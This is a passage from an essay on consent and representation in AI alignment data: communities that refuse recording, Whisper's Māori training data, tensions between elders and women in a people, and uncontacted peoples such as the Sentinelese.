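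Other people refuse because of what happened to those who agreed. Members of the Havasupai, a tribe in Arizona, gave blood in the 1990s for research on diabetes. Scientists also used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the university paid $700,000 in 2010 to settle the tribe's claims. CLEAR Global warns that in a war, a recorded voice could identify the speaker. An accurate simulation could also be dangerous, because a ministry that wanted the cattle corridor could use simulated herders to find the lowest compensation they would accept, or the argument most likely to divide them.

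A language model will still answer questions about people who refused to be recorded or interviewed, using what outsiders have written about them. A community that refuses in order to be left alone may therefore end up with a worse description that it cannot correct. Refusing may not even keep its speech out of training data. OpenAI reported that Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours labeled as Māori, and people at Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked Māori for permission.

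That is a good reason to explain the disadvantages of refusing before people decide, but it hardly justifies recording them anyway. Developers building an AI to act on what people want should not begin by ignoring what people have said about being recorded. They can also reduce the disadvantages by keeping a list of peoples who have refused, stopping the model from speaking for them, and sending any decision that affects them to delegates they choose, so that they still have a say.

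It can still be hard to tell who has refused. A council of elders may turn the interviewers away while some of the women would like to talk. The CARE principles support the people's collective authority, but the women may want to complain about that authority. Talking to them secretly could put them in danger, and leaving would mean accepting the elders' answer as the women's own. An interviewer could first ask whether women may meet separately, and look for women from the same people who live elsewhere and can speak freely, though their opinions may have changed since they moved.

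### People whom nobody should interview

In 2025, Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, counted at least 196 peoples and groups, most of them in the Amazon, who avoid contact with outsiders. An interviewer could kill them by bringing influenza or measles, to which they have little immunity. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants killed an American missionary who landed there in 2018.

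Arbital's proposal would include such peoples in the extrapolation, but no outsider knows the language of the Sentinelese, and nobody can safely ask them what they want. Their behavior makes it fairly clear that they want to be left alone, and developers could still act on that wish. Simulating their views on almost anything else would involve as much guessing as simulating Fred's.
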